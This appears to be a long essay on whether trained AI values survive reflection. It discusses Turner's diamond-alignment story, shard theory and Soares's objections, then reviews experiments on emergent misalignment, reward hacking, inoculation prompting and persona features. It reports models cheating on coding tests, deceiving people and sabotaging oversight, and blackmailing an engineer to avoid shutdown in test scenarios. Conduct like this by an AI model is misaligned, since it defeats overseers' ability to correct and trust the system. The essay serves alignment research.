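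The proofs are also evidence about how long people can stay involved in the cycle. The day after OpenAI's release, Aaronson wrote that humans appeared to have understood almost none of the proofs. He expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas behind the Riemann proof. They can rely on it in the meantime because Lean has checked it. If an AI produced plans for a company or an army at the same rate, its supervisors would fall behind just as quickly, and they would have no equivalent of Lean to check the plans.

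## Whether early values survive growing skill and reflection

If nobody can check an AI's plans, its values have to stay good without further correction, even after it can examine and change them. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (Turner, 2022) gives the most detailed account of how a trained value could last that long. In it, developers train a simple agent to care about diamonds, and the agent still cares about them after becoming far more intelligent than people.

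Turner chose diamonds to avoid the question of what people value. In his story, the AI kills everyone and then makes a great many diamonds. This counts as success because the aim was to give an AI a chosen value and have it last. He offers the story as plausible, not as a forecast. He made up many of the details and expects many to be wrong, and he thinks language models are a likelier route to advanced AI than the robot he describes. His goal is an AI that makes lots of diamonds, whatever else it cares about, rather than a pure diamond maximizer, which he considers extremely hard to build.

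### Training an agent to want diamonds

The agent first learns to predict a huge amount of data, which gives it a concept of diamonds. It then learns to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. The trainers start rewarding it for approaching diamonds only after these two stages.

Such rewards could equally strengthen a liking for shiny things, as in the example of the diamond and the bead. So the trainers also show the agent a sapphire, five chairs, a small object and a shiny white object that isn't a diamond, and penalize it for approaching any of them. Turner imagines 50 to 1,000 trials. The trainers could also look inside the network and choose cases where only its diamond concept separates the objects to approach from those to avoid.

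These trials have to come early, before the agent knows about its training and can pretend to prefer diamonds in order to protect some other value.

The tasks then get harder, progressing from walking to a diamond, to winning simulated chess games and solving real mazes, and each one ends with a diamond and a reward. The trainers also offer gambles, in which the agent can take two diamonds for certain, which brings a penalty, or a 50% chance of five, which brings a reward. The gamble yields 2.5 diamonds on average, so the agent learns to go for more diamonds rather than settle for a few.

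Turner expects the diamond shard to grow more than any other, because diamonds are present at every reward. He also expects these rewards to keep the diamond concept in use as the agent gets smarter. The agent will form concepts that no human has, and one of them might guide its behaviour instead, but the diamond concept has what Turner calls "job security" because the agent already earns its rewards by using it.

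The update rule partly supports him. Suppose the agent's weight on "diamond" has reached 3, so it approaches diamonds 95% of the time. A new concept with a weight of 0 then begins to accompany every diamond. After ten more rewards, the new concept's weight is only 0.35, because a reward changes little when the agent was already almost certain to act correctly. Without the diamond shard, the same ten rewards would have raised it to 2.26.

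This protection depends on the agent already doing well. In a hard new maze, where the agent usually fails, a rare success produces a large update that strengthens every concept involved. New concepts therefore gain influence fastest on the tasks where the agent learns most.

One commenter doubted that early learning constrains later learning so much in very large networks, where each update may change the network only slightly. The commenter also thought it too good to be true that this feature of training is exactly what alignment needs. Turner replied that "too good to be true" doesn't identify anything that would stop it from working. He is right, but experiments are still needed to measure how much early learning constrains later learning.

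### Value drift

Turner expects the agent to start thinking about its own mind because it needs to predict its own behaviour. Suppose you want pretzels only when near a bag of them. If you imagine walking past the bag and out of the house, your prediction will be wrong unless you know the bag will make you want pretzels. An agent that learns to make such predictions will learn which situations activate which shards, and eventually how training changes those shards.

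Turner calls it *value drift* when reinforcement substantially changes the balance of power among the shards active in everyday situations. Cocaine is a simple example, since its huge reward creates a strong shard that is active in unusually many situations. He also imagines Alice, an atheist dating a religious man, Rick. She wants Rick to be happy and to like her, so she finds reasons to go to church with him, such as that it's respectful and might be interesting. The pleasant mornings there reinforce her churchgoing, and she eventually converts. She would have rejected a plan to change her religion to please Rick, but she never thought of going to church that way.

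A reader asked how this could happen if all Alice's shards share one world model, since her atheism shard should also respond to the predicted conversion and bid against going. Turner's best guess was that some planning is subconscious, so not every shard responds to every prediction. That may explain Alice, but it is a problem for the diamond story, because an agent's diamond shard could also fail to respond to a gradual loss of interest in diamonds.

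Turner's agent tries to prevent value drift. It rejects updates that would make it care less about diamonds because it predicts they would lead to fewer diamonds. The agent therefore has its own alignment problem, because it wants to become smarter but needs its smarter successors to share its values. Salib (2026) goes further in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, arguing that improved AIs could threaten the unimproved originals and that this gives an AI a reason not to improve itself.

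Turner thinks the agent could solve this problem more easily than people can, because it can read and edit its own parameters, keep backups and test updates on an isolated copy. It could also set up alarms that restore an earlier version if its values change. But he admits that inspection could miss a harmful update, such as one that makes the agent stop pursuing diamonds whenever it sees a red object. Knowing about the danger isn't always enough either. Turner has sometimes told himself not to open a web page because it would change his values in ways he didn't want, but the warning doesn't always work.

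*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) calls a property of an AI *reflectively stable* if the AI would preserve it when given the choice to modify itself. A desire for diamonds is an easy case, since an AI that wants diamonds usually has a reason to go on wanting them. Willingness to accept shutdown is harder to make stable. Early researchers looked for a *utility function*, a numerical score for outcomes, that would make an AI pursue some goal while remaining indifferent to being switched off, but they found none that was reflectively stable. So even if Turner's story is right about diamonds, it may not apply to the kind of restraint that developers most want.

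### A settlement among shards

By this point the agent has several diamond subshards, along with shards for power, games and reward and a weak one for human approval. These can interfere with each other. For example, a subshard for looking at diamonds might make the agent stop to look at the ones nearby and miss its only chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere. If it had acquired the 100 first, it could have looked at the nearby ones afterwards.

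Turner expects the agent to notice such losses and rewrite itself to avoid them. He calls the resulting settlement a "values handshake". It replaces the contextual shards with one utility function that applies in every situation and reflects what the most influential shards favoured.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, asked whether shard-based agents would therefore become the single-minded optimizers that pessimists worry about. Turner agreed that many would come to optimize a utility function, but he considered this a fairly mild claim. An agent that loved dogs and diamonds would reject any utility function it expected to fill the universe with things that barely resembled either.

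Wei Dai answered that the shards might choose a bad utility function by mistake, and that competition might force AIs to become optimizers before they were ready. He also pointed out that a utility function could suit the AI but not people. The last problem seems the most serious, because it would remain even if the settlement worked perfectly.

### Soares's objections

Soares replied to the diamond story in October 2022, first arguing that training an agent only to approach diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot that approaches diamonds. Turner answered that his curriculum requires thinking, since trainers can put a diamond at the end of any difficult task. He added that reinforcement might take the agent beyond the people it had imitated by recombining the routines it learned from them. Simple formulas often outperform experts in a similar way, by better weighting the factors the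 experts identified. Turner's reply seems to answer the objection.

Soares then argued that rewarding the agent for thinking would promote goals that have little to do with diamonds, such as understanding the world or using its memory efficiently. Turner agreed that the agent would develop other shards, and his story already includes some. The question is how strong they would be. Curiosity would help with nearly every task, so it could become almost as strong as the desire for diamonds.

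Soares also expected the agent to acquire near-substitutes for the intended value, such as a liking for glittering things, for stones cut in a certain style, or for being close to diamonds regardless of how many exist. Turner asked why these would replace a desire for diamonds rather than exist alongside it. He agreed that failing to form a proper diamond shard was one of the main ways his story could go wrong, but thought fairly simple measures would plausibly prevent it.

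Wentworth thought that errors by the trainers would make this problem much worse. Turner considered trainers who reward 99% of approaches to cut gems but only 90% of approaches to uncut ones, and expected at worst a mild preference for cut gems. Wentworth replied that the dangerous errors are rewards for the wrong thing. If a fake diamond fools the trainers, their reward strengthens the agent's attraction to whatever looks like a diamond. That shard could then outweigh the shard for real diamonds when the two favor different actions.

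Turner answered that the agent would get many other rewards that have little to do with whether something looks like a diamond, such as rewards for collecting diamonds in video games. This example is doubtful, since a picture of a diamond on a screen looks like a diamond but isn't one.

Another commenter pointed out that the order of events could matter. An agent that is committed to diamonds before it discovers the trainers' mistakes may decline to exploit them, to avoid coming to value fakes. If it discovers the mistakes first, each exploit will strengthen the wrong shard. Wentworth expected agents to discover the mistakes long before they could manage their own reinforcement. That seems likely for simple mistakes, because an agent can learn that fakes earn rewards without understanding anything about training.

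Soares's most important objection is that the outcome of reflection depends heavily on how the agent resolves its internal conflicts. Most people probably couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one after another, but people can still drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency might resolve it by caring more about distant strangers or by caring less about the people in front of them. The stronger feeling doesn't always win, either. Someone who greatly enjoys sneering at their opponents and has only a faint doubt about it might side with the doubt after reflection.

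Turner replied that strength is still some evidence, because people are more likely to endorse the things they often enjoy. He also thought that sneering loses because it directly opposes other strong values, such as kindness. A desire for diamonds would conflict with a desire for staples only over resources, and the agent could use some comets for diamonds and others for staples. But his central reply was his earlier argument about value drift. An agent that decides mainly by what leads to more diamonds won't adopt a utility function that leads to fewer.

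Finally, Soares complained that Turner had changed the problem. MIRI originally asked how to build an AI that definitely optimizes one simple thing, because solving that puzzle would teach researchers how to aim a mind at a target. Turner thinks this is the wrong puzzle. He compared his proposal to advising people to use deep learning for image recognition, which was useful advice even though it didn't explain how the networks work. But engineers can test an image classifier on new photographs and fix it if it fails, while a failure in Turner's proposal might appear only once the AI was too powerful to correct.

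### Which shards are active during reflection

Turner's central reply is almost certainly true if the diamond shard controls the agent's decisions while it reflects. But context activates shards, so the diamond shard may not be active when the agent is studying its own code with no diamonds nearby.

Suppose that in a maze the agent's diamond shard bids with a strength of 10 and its shard for efficient reasoning with a strength of 4. When the agent examines its own network, the diamond shard's strength drops to 3 and the other stays at 4. The agent then considers deleting the diamond shard to speed up its thinking. It correctly predicts that it will make fewer diamonds as a result, but it deletes the shard anyway because the efficiency shard outbids the diamond shard 4 to 3. The agent knew everything that Turner's argument requires, but its diamond shard was too weak in that context to prevent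 the deletion.

Turner lists a version of this problem as an open question. He asks how to ensure that the diamond shard generalizes and connects to the agent's model of itself, so that other shards can't remove it. He also asks what happens when that model changes. An agent that values being near diamonds might discover that it is a program spread across a server farm rather than a robot, and it would then be unclear what counts as being near a diamond.

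A commenter on Soares's reply expected the shards most closely tied to reasoning to have the advantage during reflection. A shard for doing science or seeking power would already be part of the planning that does the reflecting, while other shards would seem like arbitrary urges to plan around. Seeing ice cream gives the commenter an urge to eat it, but the commenter doesn't expect to conclude after reflection that eating ice cream is a fundamental moral good. Many of the safe habits that developers train into an AI may be more like that urge.

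Another commenter suggested making reflection part of the training, by having the agent reflect and rewarding it for concluding that it wants more diamonds. This is a natural remedy if shard theory is right, but it may come too late. Turner's contrast cases work because the agent doesn't yet understand its training. An agent that can examine its own values may understand its training well enough to give the rewarded answer without meaning it.

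Chan's summary of shard theory includes the thesis that agentic shards, which pursue a goal strategically in all contexts, will eventually take control. When someone hides the Oreos to stay fit, for example, the Oreo shard rarely activates and gets little reinforcement, while the fitness shard keeps getting stronger.

In Chan's toy model, each shard has a score, and the agent follows a shard with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. If the fitness shard and the Oreo shard start with equal scores, each controls half the decisions. If the fitness shard's score then rises by 1 every month while the Oreo shard's stays the same, the fitness shard will control 73% of decisions after one month, 95% after three and 99% after five. Chan wasn't sure whether the change would look more like a seizure of power or a merger.

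In the diamond story, the diamond shard becomes the strategic one because the trainers made it useful everywhere. An AI assistant's values may develop differently, because finishing the task is a goal in almost everything the assistant does, while consideration for the user may be active mainly in conversation.

*Value drift threat models* argues that if exactly one of an AI's thousand shards is aligned with people, that isn't enough to make us safe, because the shards must fit together in a way that once optimized the training benchmark. Turner is more hopeful about minor shards. He guesses that, above some minimum, a shard's share in the settlement among shards is roughly proportional to its strength, so having more shards improves the odds that some part of the system has values he shares.

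If a thousand equal shards divided up a galaxy's resources, the one humane shard would direct a tenth of a percent of them, which is still an enormous amount. But if the shards voted on a single policy, the other 999 could outvote it. Turner's hope depends on how shards settle their conflicts, and shard theory doesn't yet provide a rule for that.

The theory may also stop describing AIs well as they get smarter. In a more recent forum discussion, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, one participant called the theory a fairly good account of how current language models make decisions, but a better theory of animals than of adult humans. On this view, more intelligence and reflection would by default make a model maximize whichever of its competing goals won out.

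The person who started the discussion had long criticized shard theory, arguing that a more agentic shard would take over, and was puzzled to find this prediction on Chan's list of the theory's own claims. The prediction can still limit the theory's usefulness. If one shard eventually takes over, a list of a model's present shards will do little to help developers unless they can also predict which shard it will be.

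### Values that absorb other values

Even a strong trained value could also lose its influence. *Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) describes how an agent can come to see its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. For example, someone who strongly values honesty might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only when it increases welfare, and start lying whenever lying is useful. An AI that values connecting emotionally with its users and appearing trustworthy might similarly come to value influence over people.

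A commenter asked why an agent would ever do this. If it cares about three things, and a simpler goal usually leads to all three, it can use that goal as a shortcut and keep checking that the three things are still happening. Ngo answered that values are often poorly defined, especially where they conflict, and that a capable mind will tend to correct parts of its thinking that don't make sense. This is quite plausible for fairness or kindness, whose limits people often argue about. It seems less likely for diamonds, because there is less confusion about what they are.

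Ngo expects agents to balance simplicity against *conservatism*, which means preserving the values they already have, so the simplest value won't necessarily win. Artificial networks are no more limited in size or data than human brains, so early advanced AIs may have less need to simplify and may be more conservative than people. He is sympathetic to shard theory but doesn't think it makes AI risk very unlikely, because a settlement among shards could leave some with almost no power.

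### Why Soares thinks niceness is unnatural

Soares's objections to the diamond story apply his earlier, more general argument about niceness. People are kind, he argues, because kindness helped their ancestors form alliances and have more children. Other traits could have had the same effect, such as a reputation for honesty or a mind that potential allies could easily read. Human kindness also has many details that could have been different, such as how long people stay patient and which kinds of cheating make them angry.

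Kindness may also depend on the design of the human brain. Soares finds it plausible that we model other people with the same machinery we use to model ourselves, which would explain why imagining someone else's pain can be painful. An AI with a different design might predict our pain accurately without being troubled by it.

Even if training did make an AI kind, Soares thinks reflection could destroy the kindness. The AI might be kind when it thinks about particular people but ruthless when it thinks about game theory. If it noticed the difference, it might trust the game theory and remove the kindness. Or it might find that it is kind only when a smiling person is in front of its camera, and discard this habit instead of extending it to people it can't see.

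Turner replied that "contingent" would be a better word than "unnatural", because if shard theory is right, niceness is a predictable outcome of how people learn. The correction is fair, but Turner still grants much of what Soares's argument requires. If kindness depends on the right conditions, developers have to know what those conditions are.

Soares's examples are most convincing for an AI that became kind only because kindness helped it cooperate. Developers can also reward kindness directly and in many settings, including abstract discussions of game theory. An AI trained this way might still discard its kindness for another reason, but that kindness would be less likely to apply only to faces.

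In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn that early progress towards humane goals "might be undone in an afternoon" once an AI begins to reflect. They imagine an AI with something like human curiosity that decides to replace it with a more efficient calculation of how much new information is worth.

Turner's argument about plans applies to this choice as well. An AI that valued being curious would predict that the replacement would end its curiosity, so it would have a reason to refuse, while an AI that valued only the discoveries its curiosity led to would not. If the developers had rewarded only discoveries, they might have no way to tell which kind of AI they had trained.

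## What training language models shows about the spread of dispositions

Turner's diamond collector is imaginary, but researchers can train a real language model on one narrow habit and measure what else changes. They usually do this by *fine-tuning*, which means giving a finished model extra training on a small set of examples. They measure dispositions, or tendencies to behave in a certain way, because it is often unclear whether a chatbot's tendency counts as a value.

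In most of these experiments, the trainers supply the answers the model learns from. Each update makes the supplied answer more likely, as though the model had given it and been rewarded. Shard theory is about strengthening computations that the model itself used, so experiments with reinforcement learning are better evidence about it.

### Insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs. Every answer contained a security flaw the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model afterwards praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

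They also trained two control models. One learned from the same requests with secure answers and stayed well behaved. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its training data explicitly asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. It also stayed well behaved on the standard questions. Since it was trained on the same bad code as the misaligned model, the code alone can't explain the difference between them.

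Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also produced broad misalignment by training models on bad advice about health, law, careers, cars and several other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong answers about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. A version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests became broadly misaligned too, so the effect doesn't depend on bad examples wearing away a model's safety training.

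Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a reasoning model. The model wrote its own answers, and a grader rewarded the wrong ones. It again became broadly misaligned, although it received only a numerical score for each answer and no examples of malice. The researchers infer that a general tendency to misbehave is easy for training to find, perhaps because the model already represents it.

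The diamond and the bead help explain why such a tendency could form. "Put security flaws in Python programs" and "harm the user" both fit every training example, just as "approach diamonds" and "approach shiny things" both fit a shiny diamond. If the network already computes something like the broader rule, and this makes the trained answer more likely, the update strengthens that computation. The trainers included no cases where the narrow and broad rules would lead to different behaviour, so nothing corrected the broad one.

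This is good evidence that a narrow habit and a wider disposition can form together, and that the disposition can then appear in situations very different from training. It gives no reason to expect that the *intended* values will spread.

### Learning to cheat

The trainers in those experiments wanted bad answers, but developers can also reward bad behaviour by accident, when a model finds a way to pass a programming test without solving the problem. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) studied this in the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses for its own products. As the model learned to cheat on coding tasks, it began to misbehave more widely. The researchers then gave it ordinary training from human feedback. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the model's misalignment after this training depended on the context.

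OpenAI's results were milder. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems and found no broad misalignment on their main test, which counts only malicious, illegal or unethical answers. On other measures, the model more often deceived people, made up facts and sabotaged oversight. Cheating seems to have spread to similar behaviour but not to general malice. This is roughly what Pope's rule about similar actions in similar circumstances would predict, though the rule doesn't specify in advance how similar they must be.

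### Asking for the bad behaviour

If requesting insecure code makes training on insecure answers less corrupting, developers could add such requests on purpose. Two teams proposed this in October 2025 and called it *inoculation prompting*. They train the model with an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, then leave the instruction out when they use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote all the answers to a set of short maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers also used Spanish and capitals in unrelated conversations. They then trained another copy of the original model on the same answers, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" added to each example. When tested without the instruction, that copy answered in English but still often used capitals.

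Their explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. The arithmetic from the diamond example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model answers in Spanish 2% of the time, and the instruction raises this to 98%. Updates are larger when the trained answer was unlikely, so the first example raises the general tendency towards Spanish by 0.98 without the instruction and by 0.02 with it. After 100 examples, a model trained without the instruction will answer in Spanish 99% of the time, while a model trained with it will do so only about 4% of the time once the instruction is removed.

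Tan and colleagues tested this idea by teaching a small model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish. After that, the prompt "You are Bob" inoculated the model against Spanish. Inoculation worked less well in a similar test with Alice, who always used capital letters.

Inoculation can also limit the spread of misalignment. Models trained on insecure code mostly stayed well behaved elsewhere when the training examples included the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". They still wrote insecure code after training, even without the instruction. Inoculation also substantially reduced the wider misbehaviour in Anthropic's production study.

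Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, tested whether models could still learn useful skills this way. They trained a small model only on programs that passed a visible test by hard-coding the expected answer, with an instruction asking for code that would pass that test and fail on other inputs. The inoculated models solved more problems correctly and cheated less than a model trained without the instruction. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model also performed better than it had before training. It had apparently learned to write working Python and follow instructions without learning to cheat.

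These results fit shard theory's account of credit assignment well. When the user asks for a cheat, the model can produce one through its existing tendency to follow instructions, so the update should do little to strengthen an inclination to cheat unasked. But the results also count against a very tight link between skills and values. Training on the same answers can teach a skill with or without the disposition that usually comes with it, depending on whether one sentence is added.

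The method is sensitive to wording. Wichers and colleagues also tried to stop a model from learning to agree with users' wrong answers. One instruction told the model to behave as if the user's solution was right. Changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective.

### Misbehaviour tied to a cue

The inoculated models still had some of the unwanted disposition. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction, then tested it with various harmless instructions. Instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought the misalignment back. The same instructions did not misalign the original model or one trained on secure code.

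The researchers also re-examined the control in which users ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose. GPT-4.1 trained this way gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when the researchers added similar classroom language to those questions, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. For GPT-4o the figure was only 0.3%.

Mixing bad examples with good ones has a similar result. In one experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes for other food. GPT-4o then gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. In another mixture, a fifth of the examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful conversations. Misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions, but rose to 22.3%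 when the model was told to write its answer as Python text.

Shard theory would predict this result. Training in a narrow range of situations builds an influence that those situations activate, and a test conducted in other situations will not detect it. The fishing trip also shows how such tests can mislead, since a developer who asked only about road trips would conclude that the model was safe.

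Later training can remove most of the misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained the model from the 6,000 insecure programs on 120 secure ones, and only 0.1% of its answers were then misaligned. Correct health advice worked nearly as well. These tests used standard questions, so they could have missed a tendency tied to code. But when Dubiński and colleagues trained a similar model on 10,000 good conversations, misaligned answers fell to 0.41% even with the Python instruction, though this was still about ten times the rate without it.

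### Right answers and wrong reasons

*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) shows that never rewarding a bad answer may not be enough to avoid all this.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each came with a faulty test. For example, a test might give 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. A program could pass only by treating that case specially, which the researchers counted as cheating. They told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated 28% of the time. They then discarded every cheating answer, checked the remaining 146 by hand, and trained the model on these honest solutions and the reasoning that preceded them. They removed the instruction to pass even by cheating from the training examples.

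The trained model cheated more on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. When the researchers left the instruction in the training examples, cheating fell, as one would expect from training on honest answers.

The reasoning explains much of the difference. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, and about a third stated an intention to pass them. In one, the model noticed that a test was wrong, considered building in a special case, and decided to start with the correct method. The answer was honest, but training also made the model more likely to consider special cases without being asked, which sometimes led to cheating.

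The effect depended on how much a model already cheated. Training on the same examples increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1, which had cheated a lot beforehand. But every model cheated more after this training than after training that kept the instruction.

Turner had suggested beforehand that perfect labels might still produce bad habits, and he counts the result as a success for the idea that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. A commenter separated two claims here. The first is that training on a written line of reasoning makes the model write similar reasoning again. The second is that training on an answer strengthens whatever hidden computation produced it, rather than some easier way of producing the same words. The experiment tests only the first claim, because the reasoning was part of the text the model trained on, while shard theory depends on something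 closer to the second.

Training on the answers alone, with the reasoning removed, would be a better test. Azarbal agreed that it would be very informative but hadn't run it. Several readers expected the extra cheating to disappear. If it did, the practical lesson about reasoning would still hold, but the experiment would no longer be much evidence about computations that a model doesn't write down.

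### Good conduct that spreads

The same process can spread good behaviour. In earlier tests, Anthropic's models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional company to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to stop this. They tested models with *honeypots*, invented situations that give a model an opportunity to pursue its goal unethically.

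Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI turned down opportunities to misbehave much like those in the test. This reduced misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When they used new examples in which the AI also explained its decision in terms of its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. The AI's actions were much the same in both sets, so the reasons seem to have made most of the difference, as they did in the perfect-labels experiment, though there they made behaviour worse.

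Their best training set was less like the test. In it, a user facing an ethical problem asks for advice, and the AI gives a thoughtful answer. The AI faces no such problem itself and has no tools to misuse. Yet a fairly small number of these conversations reduced misaligned behaviour in the honeypots to about 1%. The rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing the character the company wants Claude to have.

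Giving good advice and behaving well under pressure are different skills, and people often have only one of them, so this is an impressive case of a disposition carrying over to a new kind of task. It resembles the OpenAI study in which rewarding good conduct in health conversations reduced deception elsewhere.

A model can also learn principles before it sees them applied. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small model on different sets of documents in *Model Spec Midtraining*. One set attributed a preference for certain cheeses to valuing affordability, and the other attributed the same preference to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions.

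They also used this method on a more serious problem, testing models in a scenario where a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and could do harm to prevent this. Training on documents explaining why an AI shouldn't cling to its own survival, and then on examples of good conversations, cut misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone reduced it nearly as much. However, when trained on far more conversations that included written reasoning, the second model did about as well without the documents.

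In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) started even earlier. They trained models from scratch on text to which they had added many documents about well-behaved AIs. This reduced a measure of misalignment from 45% to 9%, and some of the benefit remained after the later stages of training.

These results support the view that good values can spread, and they suggest that developers should teach reasons as well as actions. As evidence against a sharp left turn, they have two weaknesses. A model may behave well in an invented dilemma because it recognizes the kind of scenario, and none of the experiments made the models much more capable. Kutasov and colleagues did find that their improvements persisted through reinforcement learning, which Soares might not have expected. But Anthropic uses some of its reinforcement learning to teach good conduct, so this finding doesn't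 show whether the improvements would have persisted through training purely for skill.

### Skill without the disposition

The blackmail problem is an example of skill spreading further than good conduct. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all of the harmlessness training consisted of conversations. That had worked while people mainly used the models to chat. The new models could also act on their own, using tools to read email or run programs, and when they did, they sometimes did things they had learned not to do in conversation.

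Kutasov and colleagues considered whether another part of training had rewarded the bad behaviour. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which left the models to fall back on what they had learned from human text about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. In support of this explanation, misbehaviour fell substantially when the team added descriptions of tools to its existing harmlessness exercises, even though the tools were of no use for the tasks.

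This is a small version of what Soares and Yudkowsky fear, since the models became competent at a new kind of task before they learned to behave well in it. Anthropic had limited its training cases to conversations, much as the trainers in the diamond example had limited their useful cases to jewellers' shops, which is why the beach was dangerous. It is also fairly good news, because the developers noticed the failure in testing and corrected it with more varied training.

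A narrower fix was less successful. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on situations like the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

Bad dispositions don't always spread either. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the original result on GPT-4o, then tried the experiment on 12 open-weight models. Only two became broadly misaligned consistently across repeated runs. Larger models tended to be more susceptible. The misalignment appeared after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task, and stopping training earlier prevented it while keeping an average of 93% of the performance on that task.

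The timing is hard to explain with the simplest version of shard theory. In the diamond example, the first reward changed the agent's skill and its attraction to beads together, and the changes got smaller as the agent improved. If a broad tendency to harm people were helping the model produce insecure code, we would expect that tendency to grow fastest at the beginning. Perhaps it does grow early but stays too weak to affect the answers. Wang and colleagues found something like this in GPT-4o, where a pattern linked to misalignment became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, well below the share at which the model misbehaved in tests. But they compared mixtures of data, and nobody has shown that the same thing happens over the course of training in Schreiber and Goldstein's models.

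### Characters learned from text

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a study of different kinds of emergent misalignment, acknowledges that it is still disputed why the effects of narrow training spread so broadly. Shard theory's main rival here is the *persona selection model*, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah set out for Anthropic in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). On this account, a language model learns to imitate a huge variety of people and fictional characters as it learns to predict human writing. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly deal with that character.

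On this account, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. Someone who secretly puts security flaws in a customer's program is probably not kind or conscientious. Training on such programs therefore makes the Assistant more like the sort of person who would write them, and such a person might also give harmful advice. If the customer asked for the flaws, writing the same code doesn't suggest bad character. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who plays a bully in a school play, where praise for the performance encourages the child to act rather than to bully.

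Evidence from models' internal activations directly supports this account. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's activations before and after training that made it misaligned, and looked for patterns that had become more active. The pattern that most strongly controlled misalignment, which they called the "toxic persona", was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four other models. They searched a million web documents for text that activated these patterns and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

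Thinking in terms of characters also makes some strange results easier to explain. Training a model to use old-fashioned names for birds can lead it to say that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late 1870s and 1880s. Naming birds and counting states have little in common, but a nineteenth-century writer would use those names and count 38 states. Tan and colleagues produced some misalignment by training a model to express odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

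Shard theory can accommodate much of this. Turner's example of a person who fears wolves and then quickly learns to fear bears already implied that an update depends on what the learner knows, and a network's knowledge could include a character from a novel. But in the cheese experiment, two models with exactly the same training on cheese came to value different things because of what they had read earlier, so developers can't infer a language model's values from a list of rewards alone. They also need to know what the model associated with the rewarded behaviour.

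The persona account has trouble explaining a model that turns nasty only when fishing trips come up. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which is reasonable, but a persona that appears only in certain circumstances starts to resemble a shard. The account also has to explain why different bad training sets produced different kinds of misbehaviour. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice.

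The two accounts would disagree most clearly about whether a disposition belongs to a speaker or to a situation. Suppose trainers reward the Assistant for hiding delays in shipping reports. They could then test the Assistant in a different situation by asking it medical questions, where it might hide side effects. They could also test a different speaker in a similar situation by asking the model to write a story in which a scrupulously honest captain must report a late shipment.

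| Test | If the habit belongs to the Assistant's character | If the habit belongs to the situation |
|---|---|---|
| The Assistant answers a medical question | It often hides bad news | It seldom hides bad news |
| An honest captain reports a late shipment | The captain admits the delay | The captain tends to hide it |

A shard theorist could say that the speaker is just another part of the context. That may well be true, but the theory would then fit any result unless its supporters said in advance how much the speaker matters.

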